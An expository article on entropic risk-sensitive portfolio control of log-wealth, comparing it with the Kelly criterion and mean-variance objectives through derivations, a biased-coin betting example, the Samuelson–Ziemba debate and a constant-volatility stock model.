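# Entropic risk-sensitive control of log-wealth growth, compared with Kelly and mean-variance objectives

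## Log-wealth, growth rates and the three objectives

Entropic risk-sensitive control is a method from decision theory and mathematical finance for choosing investments or bets when the investor reinvests all the proceeds. It scores a strategy by an exponential average of the logarithm of wealth, per unit of time. The risk-sensitivity parameter γ sets how heavily that average weights bad or good outcomes. The older Kelly rule, from a 1956 paper by John Kelly, maximises the expected growth of log-wealth and ignores its spread. Mean-variance analysis, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, subtracts a penalty for variance from the expected return. An investor can compare all three on the same problems by applying them to log-wealth. They lead to the same portfolio in some markets but not in others, and some of them produce plans that the investor will later want to abandon.

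### From products to sums

Reinvested wealth multiplies. Write W₀ for initial wealth and R₁, R₂, … for the factors by which wealth changes in successive periods. After n periods the investor has

Wₙ = W₀ × R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ.

Percentages mislead here. A gain of 50 per cent followed by a loss of 50 per cent turns 100 into 150 and then into 75, although the two percentages average zero. Natural logarithms turn the product into a sum:

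ln(Wₙ/W₀) = ln R₁ + ln R₂ + … + ln Rₙ.

In the example the two log returns are 0.405 and −0.693. They add up to −0.288, and exp(−0.288) is 0.75, the fraction of the money that remains.

The realised growth rate is the total log return divided by the elapsed time T, or (1/T) ln(W_T/W₀). Mi, Pan and Xu (2026), in *Dynamic Portfolio Selection under Range Value-at-Risk with Logarithmic Returns*, describe it as the average continuously compounded rate of return. The growth rate is the expectation of this realised rate. If the factors are independent draws from one distribution, the realised rate approaches the growth rate over many periods by the law of large numbers, so nearly every investor who stays invested long enough will realise a rate close to the growth rate.

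Expected wealth can grow much faster than a typical holder's wealth. Take an asset that each year multiplies the money in it by 1.5 or by 0.7, with equal chances. The average factor is 1.1, so expected wealth grows by 10 per cent a year. The average log return is only (0.405 − 0.357)/2 = 0.0244, so a typical holder's wealth grows by about 2.5 per cent a year. The expectation is higher because it includes the very large gains of a small and shrinking share of lucky histories.

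### Three scores for one strategy

Let X = ln(W_T/W₀) be the total log return of a strategy up to time T. The three objectives are:

Kelly: (1/T) E[X]

Mean-variance on log-wealth: (1/T) (E[X] + (γ/2) Var[X])

Risk-sensitive: (1/T) μ^γ(X), where μ^γ(X) = (1/γ) ln E[exp(γX)]

The quantity μ^γ(X) is the entropic utility of X. The formula divides by zero at γ = 0, but its limit there is the expectation E[X], so the Kelly objective is the γ = 0 case. The investor is risk-averse when γ is negative and risk-seeking when it is positive.

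The case for departing from the Kelly criterion is practical. In *Risk-Sensitive Dynamic Asset Management*, Bielecki and Pliska (1999) judged it "not conservative enough for most investors". They added that investors differ widely in their attitude to risk, which the Kelly criterion cannot reflect because it has no parameter.

To calculate the entropic average with γ = −1, we first convert the two log returns of the asset above, 0.405 and −0.357, to exp(−0.405) = 0.667 and exp(0.357) = 1.429. Their mean is 1.048, the logarithm of that is 0.0465, and dividing by γ gives a score of −0.0465. The bad year gets more than twice the weight of the good one, which makes the score negative. The mean-variance score with the same γ is 0.0244 − 0.0726 = −0.0482. A Kelly investor choosing between all of this asset and all cash at zero interest takes the asset, while entropic and mean-variance investors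 with γ = −1 keep the cash.

Dividing by T doesn't change any ranking when the horizon is fixed. It matters as the horizon grows, because most of the literature on the risk-sensitive objective uses the limit of (1/T) μ^γ(ln W_T) as T grows, or more exactly the lower limit, which is the lowest level the score keeps approaching if it never settles. Bielecki, Cialenco and Pitera (2013), in *Dynamic Limit Growth Indices in Discrete Time*, say they chose the lower limit to measure worst-case efficiency. Bielecki, Pliska and Sherris (2000), in *Risk sensitive asset allocation*, recommend the long-run criterion for tasks such as running a mutual fund. They advise an investor with a clear, specific planning horizon to maximise the expected utility of wealth at that date instead, provided that she can compute the answer.

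"Mean-variance" can refer to wealth, simple percentage returns or log returns, and the results differ. The log-return version is fairly recent. *Robo-Advising* (Dai, Jin and colleagues, 2021) uses it to allocate clients' money automatically. *Equilibrium Portfolio Selection under Utility-Variance Analysis of Log Returns in Incomplete Markets* (Cao, Liang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of risk aversion. Its objective is the expected value of −(1/ζ) exp(−ζX), with ζ positive, minus a variance penalty. Without the penalty, this objective would rank strategies over a given horizon exactly as entropic utility with γ = −ζ does, because taking a logarithm preserves order.

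Trading off the mean of terminal wealth against its risk can fail, which is one reason to work with log returns instead. Mi and colleagues recall that when risk is measured by averaging the worst quantiles of wealth, the problem may have no sensible solution and may push the investor into extreme leverage. The logarithm is concave, so it rewards each further gain in wealth less and reduces the incentive to borrow. Mi and colleagues also repeat an old criticism of variance, that it counts unexpected gains as risk as well as unexpected losses.

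### What the exponential average contains

Variance is only part of what the entropic utility takes in. To see the rest, write m for the mean of X and Y = X − m for the deviation from it. Since exp(γX) = exp(γm) exp(γY),

μ^γ(X) = m + (1/γ) ln E[exp(γY)].

Expand the exponential in powers of γ. The first-order term drops out because Y has mean zero, which leaves

E[exp(γY)] = 1 + (γ²/2) E[Y²] + (γ³/6) E[Y³] + (γ⁴/24) E[Y⁴] + …

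Next apply ln(1 + z) = z − z²/2 + … and divide by γ. With σ² for the variance, the result is

μ^γ(X) = m + (γ/2) σ² + (γ²/6) E[Y³] + (γ³/24) (E[Y⁴] − 3σ⁴) + …

The expansion holds for γ near zero when E[exp(γX)] is finite on both sides of zero. Its first two terms are the mean-variance objective. The third term is γ²/6 times the third central moment, which is negative when the distribution has a long tail of losses. Since γ²/6 is positive whatever the sign of γ, such a tail makes this term lower the score for both risk-averse and risk-seeking agents. The fourth term depends on how heavy the two tails are together, compared with a normal distribution of the same variance.

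In the running example, the two log returns are equally far from their mean, so the third moment is zero. At γ = −1 the fourth-order term is 0.0018. Adding it raises the mean-variance value from −0.0482 to −0.0465, which matches the exact entropic score to four decimals.

For a normal X every term after the variance vanishes. The expectation of exp(γX) is an integral whose exponent is γx − (x − m)²/(2σ²). Completing the square turns this into

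γm + γ²σ²/2 − (x − m − γσ²)²/(2σ²).

The last part is the exponent of another normal density, with the same variance and a shifted mean, and that density integrates to one. Hence E[exp(γX)] = exp(γm + γ²σ²/2), and taking the logarithm and dividing by γ gives m + (γ/2)σ². Bielecki and Pliska note that the risk-sensitive score is therefore exactly the growth rate with a variance penalty when wealth follows geometric Brownian motion, the standard continuous-time model in which log returns are normal.

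When log returns are not normal, truncating the series can make the mean-variance score reject a gamble that cannot lose. For example, a free ticket might multiply wealth by about 148 (a log return of 5) with probability 0.01 and otherwise leave it unchanged. Its log return has mean 0.05 and variance 0.2475, so its mean-variance score at γ = −1 is 0.05 − 0.124 = −0.074, and an investor who follows that score declines the ticket. Its entropic score is 0.010, so an investor who follows that score keeps it. The entropic utility can never rank a strategy below another that pays less in every circumstance, but the mean-variance score can when large gains inflate the variance.

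Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, identify a case where this problem cannot occur. They derive the mean minus half the variance from a family of well-behaved criteria, but only for random quantities that never exceed their mean by more than one. A log return of one above the mean leaves an investor with about 170 per cent more wealth than the typical result, so monthly returns on ordinary shares stay well within this limit, though the free ticket far exceeds it.

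### Power utility under another name

Economists usually describe attitudes to risk by a utility function of wealth, and the entropic utility of log-wealth is an old acquaintance of theirs. Because exp(γ ln W) = W^γ,

μ^γ(ln W) = (1/γ) ln E[W^γ] = ln (E[W^γ])^(1/γ).

The entropic utility of log-wealth is ln C, where C is the certainty equivalent of a random wealth W under power utility, u(w) = w^γ/γ. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that gives the same expected utility as W, so C^γ/γ = E[W^γ]/γ and C = (E[W^γ])^(1/γ). Relative risk aversion, the usual measure of caution about proportional gains and losses, is −w u″(w)/u′(w), which equals 1 − γ for power utility.

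For the asset that returns 1.5 or 0.7 on each unit invested, the certainty equivalent is the arithmetic mean (1.1) at γ = 1, the geometric mean (1.025) at γ = 0, and the harmonic mean (0.955) at γ = −1. As γ falls further, the certainty equivalent approaches the worst outcome, 0.7.

The identity also shows that being risk-neutral in log-wealth differs from being risk-neutral in wealth. A Kelly investor is risk-neutral in log-wealth, but her relative risk aversion in wealth is 1, so she would refuse an even bet of half her fortune. An investor with γ = 0.5 is risk-seeking in log-wealth but still has a relative risk aversion of 0.5 in wealth. Investors are risk-neutral in wealth only at γ = 1. The sign of γ also determines how the objective treats ruin. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, any strategy with a chance of total loss scores minus infinity when γ is zero or negative.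 When γ is positive, total loss contributes zero to E[W^γ], and the score can remain finite.

Per unit of time, ln C is a rate of interest. *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023) uses this transformation of expected power utility to compare an ordinary utility maximiser with a growth-rate maximiser on one scale, taking normal log returns as the test case. On that scale, the growth-rate maximiser is the investor with a relative risk aversion of 1. Pitera and Stettner (2022), in *Discrete-Time Risk Sensitive Portfolio Optimization with Proportional Transaction Costs*, link the long-run score to the "equivalent safe rate", the safe return that an investor would find as good as the risky portfolio. For the example asset and γ = −1, that rate is −4.65 per cent a year, continuously compounded, so the investor would pay to avoid holding only this asset.

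A negative γ also buys a guarantee about shortfalls. Let J be the risk-sensitive score up to time T, so that E[exp(γX)] = exp(γJT), and let ℓ be some growth rate below J. When γ is negative, the event that the realised rate is ℓ or less is the same event as exp(γX) ≥ exp(γℓT). Markov's inequality limits the chance that a positive quantity reaches a given level to its expectation divided by that level, and so

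P(realised growth rate ≤ ℓ) ≤ exp(−|γ| (J − ℓ) T).

The probability of a shortfall falls exponentially with the horizon, and a higher score J lowers the bound. Bielecki and Pliska were referring to this when they wrote that the criterion protects an investor against large deviations of the realised growth rate from its expectation. For the example asset, with γ = −1, ℓ = −0.1 and a horizon of fifty years, the bound is about 7 per cent. The true probability is 0.8 per cent, so the bound is loose, but it requires no knowledge of the distribution beyond J.

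The tightest bound of this form for that target comes from γ near −0.9, and a different target would give a different γ. *Long time asymptotics for optimal investment* (2014) develops this link into a theory in which the investor chooses a target growth rate, which then determines her relative risk aversion, 1 − γ. This helps an investor who doesn't know her γ but knows what growth rate she would regret missing.

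### Sure amounts and independent periods

Two properties make the entropic utility convenient for wealth that accumulates. If c is a sure amount, then E[exp(γ(X + c))] = exp(γc) E[exp(γX)], and so

μ^γ(X + c) = μ^γ(X) + c.

Adding a constant to log-wealth multiplies wealth by a fixed factor. Doubling the initial wealth adds ln 2 to every strategy's score and does not change their ranking, so the best proportions to hold do not depend on how rich the investor is. In the long-run version, the score is divided by T, so the ln 2 term vanishes as T grows.

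If X and Y are independent, the expectation of exp(γX) exp(γY) is the product of the two expectations, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum:

μ^γ(X + Y) = μ^γ(X) + μ^γ(Y).

If years are independent and identically distributed, each objective gives the same score per year over n years as over one. The difference between the entropic and mean-variance scores therefore persists over long horizons. In the example, the entropic score is −0.0465 a year over both one year and a thousand, and the mean-variance score stays at −0.0482. The difference persists even though the central limit theorem makes the sum of many log returns nearly normal, and the two objectives agree for a normal quantity. The theorem describes the bulk of the distribution, but much of the exponential average comes from rare histories far out in the tail, where the normal approximation fails.

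The popular reading of the long-run criterion as growth rate minus a variance penalty holds only if the terms beyond the variance, divided by time, vanish as time passes. Pitera and Stettner (2015) state this condition in *Long run risk sensitive portfolio with general factors* and point out that many standard models meet it. Independent returns that are not normal generally do not, although the error is small for small γ.

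The entropic score also depends on whether returns are independent across years. Suppose one coin toss decides the results of both of the next two years, so that the asset returns 1.5 twice or 0.7 twice. At γ = −1, the entropic score over the two years is −0.217, compared with −0.093 for two independent tosses. The expected log return is the same in both cases, so the Kelly score does not change.

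The mean-variance objective also has both properties, because adding a sure amount doesn't change the variance and the variances of independent quantities add. Neither property is therefore a reason to prefer one objective to the other. Unlike the mean-variance objective, the entropic utility never counts a free lottery ticket as a loss, and an investor who uses it can evaluate a plan backwards, stage by stage, and get the same answer as evaluating it all at once.

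### The name and the origin

The entropic utility is the exponential average defined above, and mathematicians call its negative the entropic risk measure. The name reflects the fact that the utility can also be written as a worst-case expectation with a penalty, measured in relative entropy, for departing from the assumed probabilities. Unlike Shannon entropy, which depends only on the probabilities, the entropic utility also depends on the amounts at stake. The Shannon entropy of the example asset is ln 2, and it would still be ln 2 if the two factors were 15 and 0.07.

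The criterion came from control theory. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz trace it to Howard and Matheson's *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972), which studied systems that move randomly between states, with probabilities that depend on a decision-maker's actions. Howard and Matheson maximised the certainty equivalent of the total reward, working backwards from the final date for finite processes and improving a stationary policy step by step for infinite ones. David Jacobson applied the exponential criterion to linear systems in 1973 and connected it with games against an opponent. Peter Whittle studied the linear case with Gaussian noise in 1981.

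Finance adopted the risk-sensitive criterion later. Bielecki, Pliska and Sherris list a few forerunners, including a 1994 model of how a firm should divide its assets between liquid and illiquid ones. From 1999 on, Bielecki and Pliska built the criterion into a full portfolio model in which expected returns depend on interest rates, dividend yields and other economic factors. Their reasons were largely computational. A finite horizon tends to produce strategies that change over time, while an infinite horizon allows a strategy that depends only on the current state of the economy. Bielecki and Pliska (2003) argued in *Economic Properties of the Risk Sensitive Criterion for Portfolio Management* that the criterion does what practitioners already do, which is to find the best trade-off between average return and average volatility. That description is fair as long as the first two terms of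 the expansion dominate.

### Converting the notation

Authors use different signs and scales for the risk parameter, and some use the letter γ for something else. The table converts their symbols to the convention above, in which negative γ means risk aversion. V and W both stand for wealth, and R stands for its logarithm.

| Source | Criterion as printed | Printed parameter | Value in terms of γ |
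|---|---|---|---|
| Bielecki and Pliska | −(2/θ) ln E[exp(−(θ/2) ln V)] | θ | −2γ |
| Davis and Lleo | −(1/θ) ln E[exp(−θ ln V)] | θ | −γ |
| Dai and colleagues | E[R] − (γ/2) Var[R] | γ, positive | −γ |
| Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz | −(1/γ) ln E[exp(−γX)] | γ | −γ |
| *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* | E[W^(1−γ)]/(1−γ) | γ | 1 − γ |

In Bielecki and Pliska's notation, the variance penalty has coefficient θ/4. *Optimal strategies of investment in a linear stochastic model of market* (Kambarbaeva and Rozanova, 2015) restates it in the same form. Setting θ = −2γ turns the penalty term, −θ/4 times variance, into the familiar γ/2 times variance.

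The row for Mark Davis and Sébastien Lleo uses the formula in *Asset Management via Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control* (Davis, 2010), which summarizes their joint work. *Risk Sensitive Investment Management with Affine Processes* (2010) has the same formula. Davis's lecture slides from that year, *Risk-sensitive asset management with jump-diffusion price processes*, instead adopt Bielecki and Pliska's scaling, but they print the variance coefficient as θ/2, where the expansion gives θ/4.

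The 2022 preprint by Pitera and Stettner omits the logarithm from the entropic utility, printing it as (1/γ) E[exp(γX)] both where it introduces the utility and where it states the objective. Read literally, this formula would give a sure amount c the value exp(γc)/γ instead of c. For negative γ, it would also give every strategy with steadily growing wealth a long-run score of zero, so good and mediocre strategies would score the same. The preprint's proofs include the logarithm, and the 2015 paper by Pitera and Stettner prints the definition correctly.

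## A repeated bet on a biased coin

The asset in the last example was all or nothing, but most bettors can choose how much to risk. The simplest case is an even-money bet on a biased coin, which the bettor wins with probability p = 0.6 and loses with probability q = 0.4. Before each toss she stakes a fraction f of her wealth, so a win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. Because the tosses are independent, the fraction that is best for one toss is also the best fixed fraction for a thousand.

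### Two stakes for one coin

The growth rate per toss is

g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + q ln(1 − f).

Its derivative is zero where p/(1 + f) = q/(1 − f), which gives f = p − q = 2p − 1 = 0.2. Kelly derived this stake in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956) for a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable private wire. The maximum growth rate equals the rate at which the wire transmits information. In natural logarithms, this is ln 2 minus the Shannon entropy of the coin, or 0.6931 − 0.6730 = 0.0201 per toss here, so money grows faster when the coin is more predictable.

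The entropic bettor maximises (1/γ) ln[p(1 + f)^γ + q(1 − f)^γ]. For γ below 1, the derivative is zero where

p(1 + f)^(γ−1) = q(1 − f)^(γ−1).

Rearranging gives (1 + f)/(1 − f) = k, with k = (p/q)^(1/(1−γ)), and so

f = (k − 1)/(k + 1).

At γ = 0, k is p/q and the formula gives the Kelly stake. At γ = −1, k is the square root of 1.5, or 1.2247, and the stake is 0.101.

| Stake chosen by | f | Mean log growth per toss | Standard deviation | Entropic score at γ = −1 |
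|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly (γ = 0) | 0.200 | 0.0201 | 0.199 | 0 |
| Entropic, γ = −1 | 0.101 | 0.0151 | 0.099 | 0.0102 |
| No bet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cautious bettor gives up a quarter of the growth and halves the standard deviation. The growth curve is nearly flat around its peak, so the last part of the Kelly stake adds a lot of risk and little growth. The halving is exact because the standard deviation is proportional to the difference between the log returns of a win and a loss, which is ln k = ln(p/q)/(1 − γ). The stake is slightly more than half of Kelly's.

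After 100 tosses with the expected 60 wins, the Kelly bettor has 7.5 times her initial wealth and the entropic bettor has 4.5 times hers. The Kelly bettor loses money if she wins 55 tosses or fewer, which happens about 18 per cent of the time. The entropic bettor loses money if she wins 52 or fewer, which happens about 6 per cent of the time.

A positive γ pushes the stake above Kelly's. At γ = 0.5 the formula gives a stake of 0.385, with a growth rate of only 0.001. The growth rate falls to zero at a stake of about 0.389. If a bettor regularly stakes more than that, her wealth will almost surely shrink towards zero, even though every bet is in her favour. As γ approaches 1, the stake approaches her entire wealth.

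### The mean-variance stake

The variance of the log return is pq[ln((1 + f)/(1 − f))]². Adding γ/2 times this to the growth rate and setting the derivative to zero gives

f = 2p − 1 + 2γpq ln((1 + f)/(1 − f)).

The unknown stake appears on both sides, so the equation needs a numerical solution. At γ = −1 it is 0.102, with a mean of 0.0152 and a standard deviation of 0.100. No bettor would notice the difference from the entropic stake on this coin. With a larger advantage the gap opens:

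| Probability of winning | Kelly stake | Entropic stake, γ = −1 | Mean-variance stake, γ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.200 | 0.101 | 0.102 |
| 0.75 | 0.500 | 0.268 | 0.282 |
| 0.90 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.568 |

When a coin usually wins, the distribution of outcomes has a long tail of losses. Variance doesn't measure this asymmetry, so a mean-variance bettor stakes more than an entropic bettor would, and the difference is greatest when losses are rare and large.

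### Why full Kelly is worth nothing at γ = −1

At γ = −1 the entropic score of a stake f is −ln[p/(1 + f) + q/(1 − f)]. At the Kelly stake the bracket is 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the score is zero. Not betting also scores zero, so a bettor with γ = −1 is indifferent between betting full Kelly and not betting. The same is true for any p between one half and one, because the Kelly stake makes 1 + f equal to 2p and 1 − f equal to 2q, so each term in the bracket is one half.

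The zero follows from a general property of Kelly betting. Breiman (1961), in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, proved that the expected ratio of any other strategy's wealth to Kelly wealth is at most one. One such strategy is not betting, which keeps wealth at 1. The expected value of 1/W under Kelly betting, where W is wealth, therefore cannot exceed one, and on this coin it equals one exactly. The γ = −1 bettor has utility −1/W, so she judges a stake only by this expectation. The Kelly stake is her break-even point, as 0.389 is for the Kelly bettor, and any larger stake is worse for her than not betting.

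The bet almost surely makes the bettor rich but has no value to her, because the unlikely histories in which she does badly keep their weight in her average of reciprocal wealth. The probability that she wins only half of T tosses shrinks roughly as exp(−0.0204T). In those histories a Kelly bettor's wealth also shrinks as exp(−0.0204T), so its reciprocal grows as fast as the probability falls. These histories therefore carry as much weight in her average after ten thousand tosses as after a hundred.

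Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2026), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, turn this reasoning into a general formula for long horizons. For a bettor with negative γ on the coin, the score of a stake f is the minimum, over all winning frequencies r, of

r ln(1 + f) + (1 − r) ln(1 − f) + D(r, p)/|γ|,

where D(r, p) = r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) is the relative entropy, the rate at which the frequency r becomes improbable. The bettor looks for the history that would hurt most, after an allowance for its rarity. At the entropic stake the minimum is at r = 0.5505. The log growth there is 0.0051 and the allowance for rarity is 0.0050, which add up to the score in the table, apart from rounding.

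The entropic stake of 0.101 equals 2 × 0.5505 − 1, which is the Kelly stake for a coin that wins 55 per cent of the time. Eden and colleagues show more generally that an investor with constant relative risk aversion holds the Kelly portfolio for a distorted set of probabilities. Advance information is therefore worth surprisingly little to her. Suppose a reliable oracle offers to tell the γ = −1 bettor what share of her tosses she will win. Over a long enough horizon, she would refuse any fixed reduction in her growth rate, however small, in exchange for this information, because her score depends almost entirely on histories with 55 per cent wins and she already has the right stake for those.

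### The dispute over Kelly

Kelly chose the logarithm because it "is additive in repeated bets" and the law of large numbers therefore applies to it, without claiming that it describes how anyone values money. In his counterexample, a gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but forbids him to reinvest the winnings. He should then put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. He should follow the growth rule only when his winnings compound, even though he values money the same way in both cases.

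With reinvestment, staking everything on each toss maximises expected wealth, which grows by a factor of 1.2 per toss on the 0.6 coin. But the gambler sooner or later goes broke. Kelly claimed that in an endless game his own stake will, with probability one, "eventually get ahead and stay ahead" of any other fixed fraction. He conceded that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune against ruin.

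Breiman extended the comparison from fixed fractions to strategies that react to past results in any way. He proved that none of them can outgrow Kelly's without limit, and that any strategy that does not come close to Kelly's in the long run falls behind it without limit. He also showed that, as a target sum grows, no strategy has a shorter expected time to reach it than Kelly's. On the coin, multiplying wealth by 100 takes about 229 tosses at the Kelly stake and about 304 at the entropic stake, ignoring the slight overshoot on the last toss. Breiman noted that a different, more intricate strategy maximises the chance of reaching a given sum within n plays.

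The economist Paul Samuelson objected to treating these theorems as investment advice. His 1971 paper, *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (Samuelson, reprinted 2011), argues that for an investor with power utility, W^γ/γ with γ not zero, the Kelly rule is suboptimal at every horizon and never becomes a good approximation to her best rule. In his 1979 paper, *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (Samuelson, reprinted 2011), he granted that a log maximiser will beat him with probability tending to one. He would still act on his own taste for risk, because the log maximiser could be far behind in the few cases that matter most to him. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) also interprets the critique as an objection to the idea that Kelly betting suits all investors, not as a charge of inconsistency.

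Samuelson illustrated the point in letters to William Ziemba, a finance scholar who defended Kelly betting. A stock returns either 4 or 0.25 for each unit invested, with equal chances, and cash earns nothing. Dick has logarithmic utility and puts half his money in the stock. Harriet has utility −1/W, which is γ = −1, and puts in two ninths. Her certainty equivalent is 1.11 for each unit of wealth at two ninths, but exactly 1 at one half, for the same reason that the Kelly stake on the coin scored zero. For Harriet, switching to Dick's portfolio is equivalent to losing 10 per cent of her wealth every period. The loss compounds, so after ten periods her certainty equivalent is 35 per cent of what it would have been under her own rule.

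Defenders of the Kelly rule accept most of this criticism. In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, Ziemba (2016) calls Samuelson's points theoretically correct and says that they "sharpen the theory". He agrees that the Kelly rule maximises expected utility only for the logarithm, and denies that its proponents ever claimed more. He also reports a simulation that supports Samuelson's case. It has a thousand runs of 700 favourable bets, each returning 1.14 on average per unit staked. The worst Kelly run turned 1,000 into 18, while the median run ended with 17,269 and 166 runs ended with more than 100 times the starting wealth. Staking half as much lowered the median to 8,043, and only one run gained that much. However, the worst run ended with 145, and 46 runs ended without a profit, compared with 130 under Kelly.

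These figures describe the tradeoff well, but they don't show which side of it to choose. Ziemba's list of famous investors who seem to use Kelly betting, including Warren Buffett and George Soros, doesn't show this either. He admits there is no direct proof that these investors use it, and a list of successful investors leaves out everyone who bet the same way and failed.

The Kelly bettor's advantage can also take many tosses to become reliable. If the Kelly and entropic bettors bet on the same coin, the Kelly bettor has about a 70 per cent chance of being ahead after 100 tosses, and it takes about 1,070 tosses to raise this to 95 per cent. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* similarly finds that the log strategy can need a large number of plays to pull ahead with risky ventures and undiversified speculative shares, but that a moderate number can be enough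 when risk is low. *Betting Around the Clock* (2026) lets bets arrive on a random clock instead of at a steady pace. In its model, the Kelly rule delivers less growth on average when the clock is more variable, and growth approaches the rate Kelly predicted only as that variability vanishes. The paper measures growth through an exponential average over the random clock, so risk matters again at long horizons, much as it does in the entropic score.

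Harry Markowitz, quoted by Ziemba, offers a sharper defence of the Kelly rule. He says Samuelson is right if the investor's utility function for final wealth stays the same as the game gets longer, but the Kelly rule is asymptotically optimal if the utility function for the achieved growth rate stays the same instead. This is because the variance of the growth rate over T tosses is σ²/T, where σ² is the variance of the log return on one toss. As T grows, that variation matters less and less to a bettor whose aversion to it is fixed.

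The entropic objective sits between these two positions. In terms of the realised growth rate G, it is (1/(γT)) ln E[exp(γTG)], so the aversion to variation in G is |γ|T, which rises in proportion to the horizon. The variance of G falls in the same proportion, so the risk penalty stays at σ²|γ|/2 to second order. Under this objective, as Samuelson argued, a longer horizon never dilutes the risk and winning almost surely isn't decisive. His investor with power utility is the standard case.

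The entropic objective is consistent with nearly everything else Kelly and Breiman argued. The γ = −1 bettor accepts that she will almost surely end up behind the Kelly bettor, and by an ever larger factor. She still measures success in log-wealth per unit of time and stakes a constant fraction that depends on neither her wealth nor the number of tosses left. But Samuelson's objection applies to every utility function, and the entropic objective covers only those with constant relative risk aversion. Eden and colleagues also study investors who are drawn to great wealth and very afraid of ruin, with a different degree of risk aversion at each extreme. Such an investor does best by splitting her money between two Kelly portfolios, one chosen for an optimistic set of frequencies and one for a pessimistic set.

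### A penalty on the variance of the average

Hsieh and Wong (2024), in *On Risk-Sensitive Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, use a criterion that looks like the mean-variance objective but falls on Markowitz's side of the dispute. With X for the log return over n steps, they maximise

(1/n) E[X] − (ρ/(2n²)) Var[X],

where ρ is zero or positive. For a single step this is the mean-variance objective on log-wealth, with ρ = −γ. They call it risk-sensitive, although no exponential average is involved.

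Hsieh and Wong's betting example is the same coin bet, except that the risky alternative gains or loses half of the amount put into it, so an allocation K corresponds to a stake f = K/2. For p = 0.6 and one step, they report that the best K falls from 0.4 at ρ = 0 to about 0.365 at ρ = 0.1 and 0.2035 at ρ = 1. The last figure corresponds to a stake of 0.102, in line with the mean-variance calculation above. For p = 0.75, K falls from 1 to 0.564 over the same range of ρ. They conclude that the allocation becomes more sensitive to ρ as the chance of winning rises. This is true of the absolute change in K, but the proportional change is smaller at p = 0.75 (44 per cent) than at p = 0.6 (49 per cent).

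They also prove conditions that any optimal allocation must satisfy. In general these conditions don't guarantee an optimum, because the variance of log-wealth may not be convex in the allocation, and the criterion could then have several local peaks. For the coin, the variance is convex and the conditions are sufficient. The entropic objective doesn't have this problem for any γ below 1, since expected power utility is concave in the stake for any distribution of returns.

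The criteria differ when n exceeds one. Hsieh and Wong's criterion divides the variance of total log-wealth by n², which penalises variation in the average growth rate, while the mean-variance objective in this comparison divides it by n. In their model the investor does not trade during the n steps. If she instead resets her stake before every toss, the variance of X is n times that of one toss, and their criterion becomes the mean-variance objective with γ = −ρ/n. A bettor with ρ = 1 then stakes 0.102 when planning for one toss, 0.182 for ten and 0.198 for a hundred.

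## One stock with constant drift and volatility

Trading a stock resembles making a long run of small, frequent coin bets. If its price follows geometric Brownian motion, the percentage change over each short interval is a steady drift plus normal noise. Write μ for the drift (the expected return per year) and σ for the volatility (the size of the noise over a year). In a short interval dt the price S changes by

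dS/S = μ dt + σ dB,

where dB has mean zero and variance dt and is independent from one interval to the next. The investor can also hold a riskless deposit that pays interest at rate r, and she can borrow at the same rate. The excess return of the stock is e = μ − r.

### From the price to log-wealth

Suppose she keeps a constant fraction f of her wealth in the stock, trading continually to restore that fraction after every price move. Her wealth W then follows

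dW/W = (r + fe) dt + fσ dB.

To find the change in log-wealth, apply ln(1 + x) = x − x²/2 + … to this small change. The square of the noise term averages f²σ² dt, which is of the same order as the drift, so it has to stay. All later terms are smaller and drop out:

d ln W = (r + fe − f²σ²/2) dt + fσ dB.

Over T years, the total log return is therefore normal, with mean (r + fe − f²σ²/2)T and variance f²σ²T. Leverage multiplies the excess return by f but the loss from volatility by f². For example, a fall of 10 per cent followed by a rise of 10 per cent leaves a loss of 1 per cent, and doubling both moves raises the loss to 4 per cent. Brockwell (2021), in *Fractional Growth Portfolio Investment*, warns against assuming that tripling the leverage triples the log return.

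### The best constant fraction

For a normal log return, the entropic utility is exactly the mean plus γ/2 times the variance. The score per year is

r + fe − (1 − γ) f²σ²/2,

and for γ below 1 it is highest at

f = e / ((1 − γ)σ²).

Kelly's fraction is e/σ², and an investor with parameter γ holds 1/(1 − γ) times as much. In this market, each negative γ therefore corresponds to one fractional Kelly strategy, which holds a fixed share of the Kelly position (half, for γ = −1).

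The mean-variance objective on log-wealth is the same expression as the entropic objective, so the best constant fraction is the same under both. For the coin, their answers differed most when the bettor usually won and were almost the same when her chance of winning was close to one half. The stock is the limiting case of small, nearly even bets. With an excess return of 5 per cent a year and a volatility of 20 per cent, a week's trading is roughly a coin that moves the price by 2.8 per cent and comes up in the investor's favour 51.7 per cent of the time. *Optimal Betting* (Hakobyan and Lototsky, 2025) proves that wealth from such small bets converges to geometric Brownian motion as the bets become more frequent.

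Robert Merton showed in 1969 that constant fractions are optimal here for power utility, so they are also optimal for the entropic investor. A mean-variance investor can score higher by adjusting the fraction in response to past gains and losses.

The table uses an excess return of 5 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent. Growth and scores are per year, in excess of the interest rate.

| Share of Kelly | Best for γ = | Held in stock | Excess growth | Volatility of wealth | Score at γ = −1 |
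|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −3 | 31.25% | 1.367% | 6.25% | 1.172% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 62.5% | 2.344% | 12.5% | 1.563% |
| 0.8 | −0.25 | 100% | 3.000% | 20% | 1.000% |
| 1 | 0 | 125% | 3.125% | 25% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1/3 | 187.5% | 2.344% | 37.5% | −4.688% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 250% | 0 | 50% | −12.5% |

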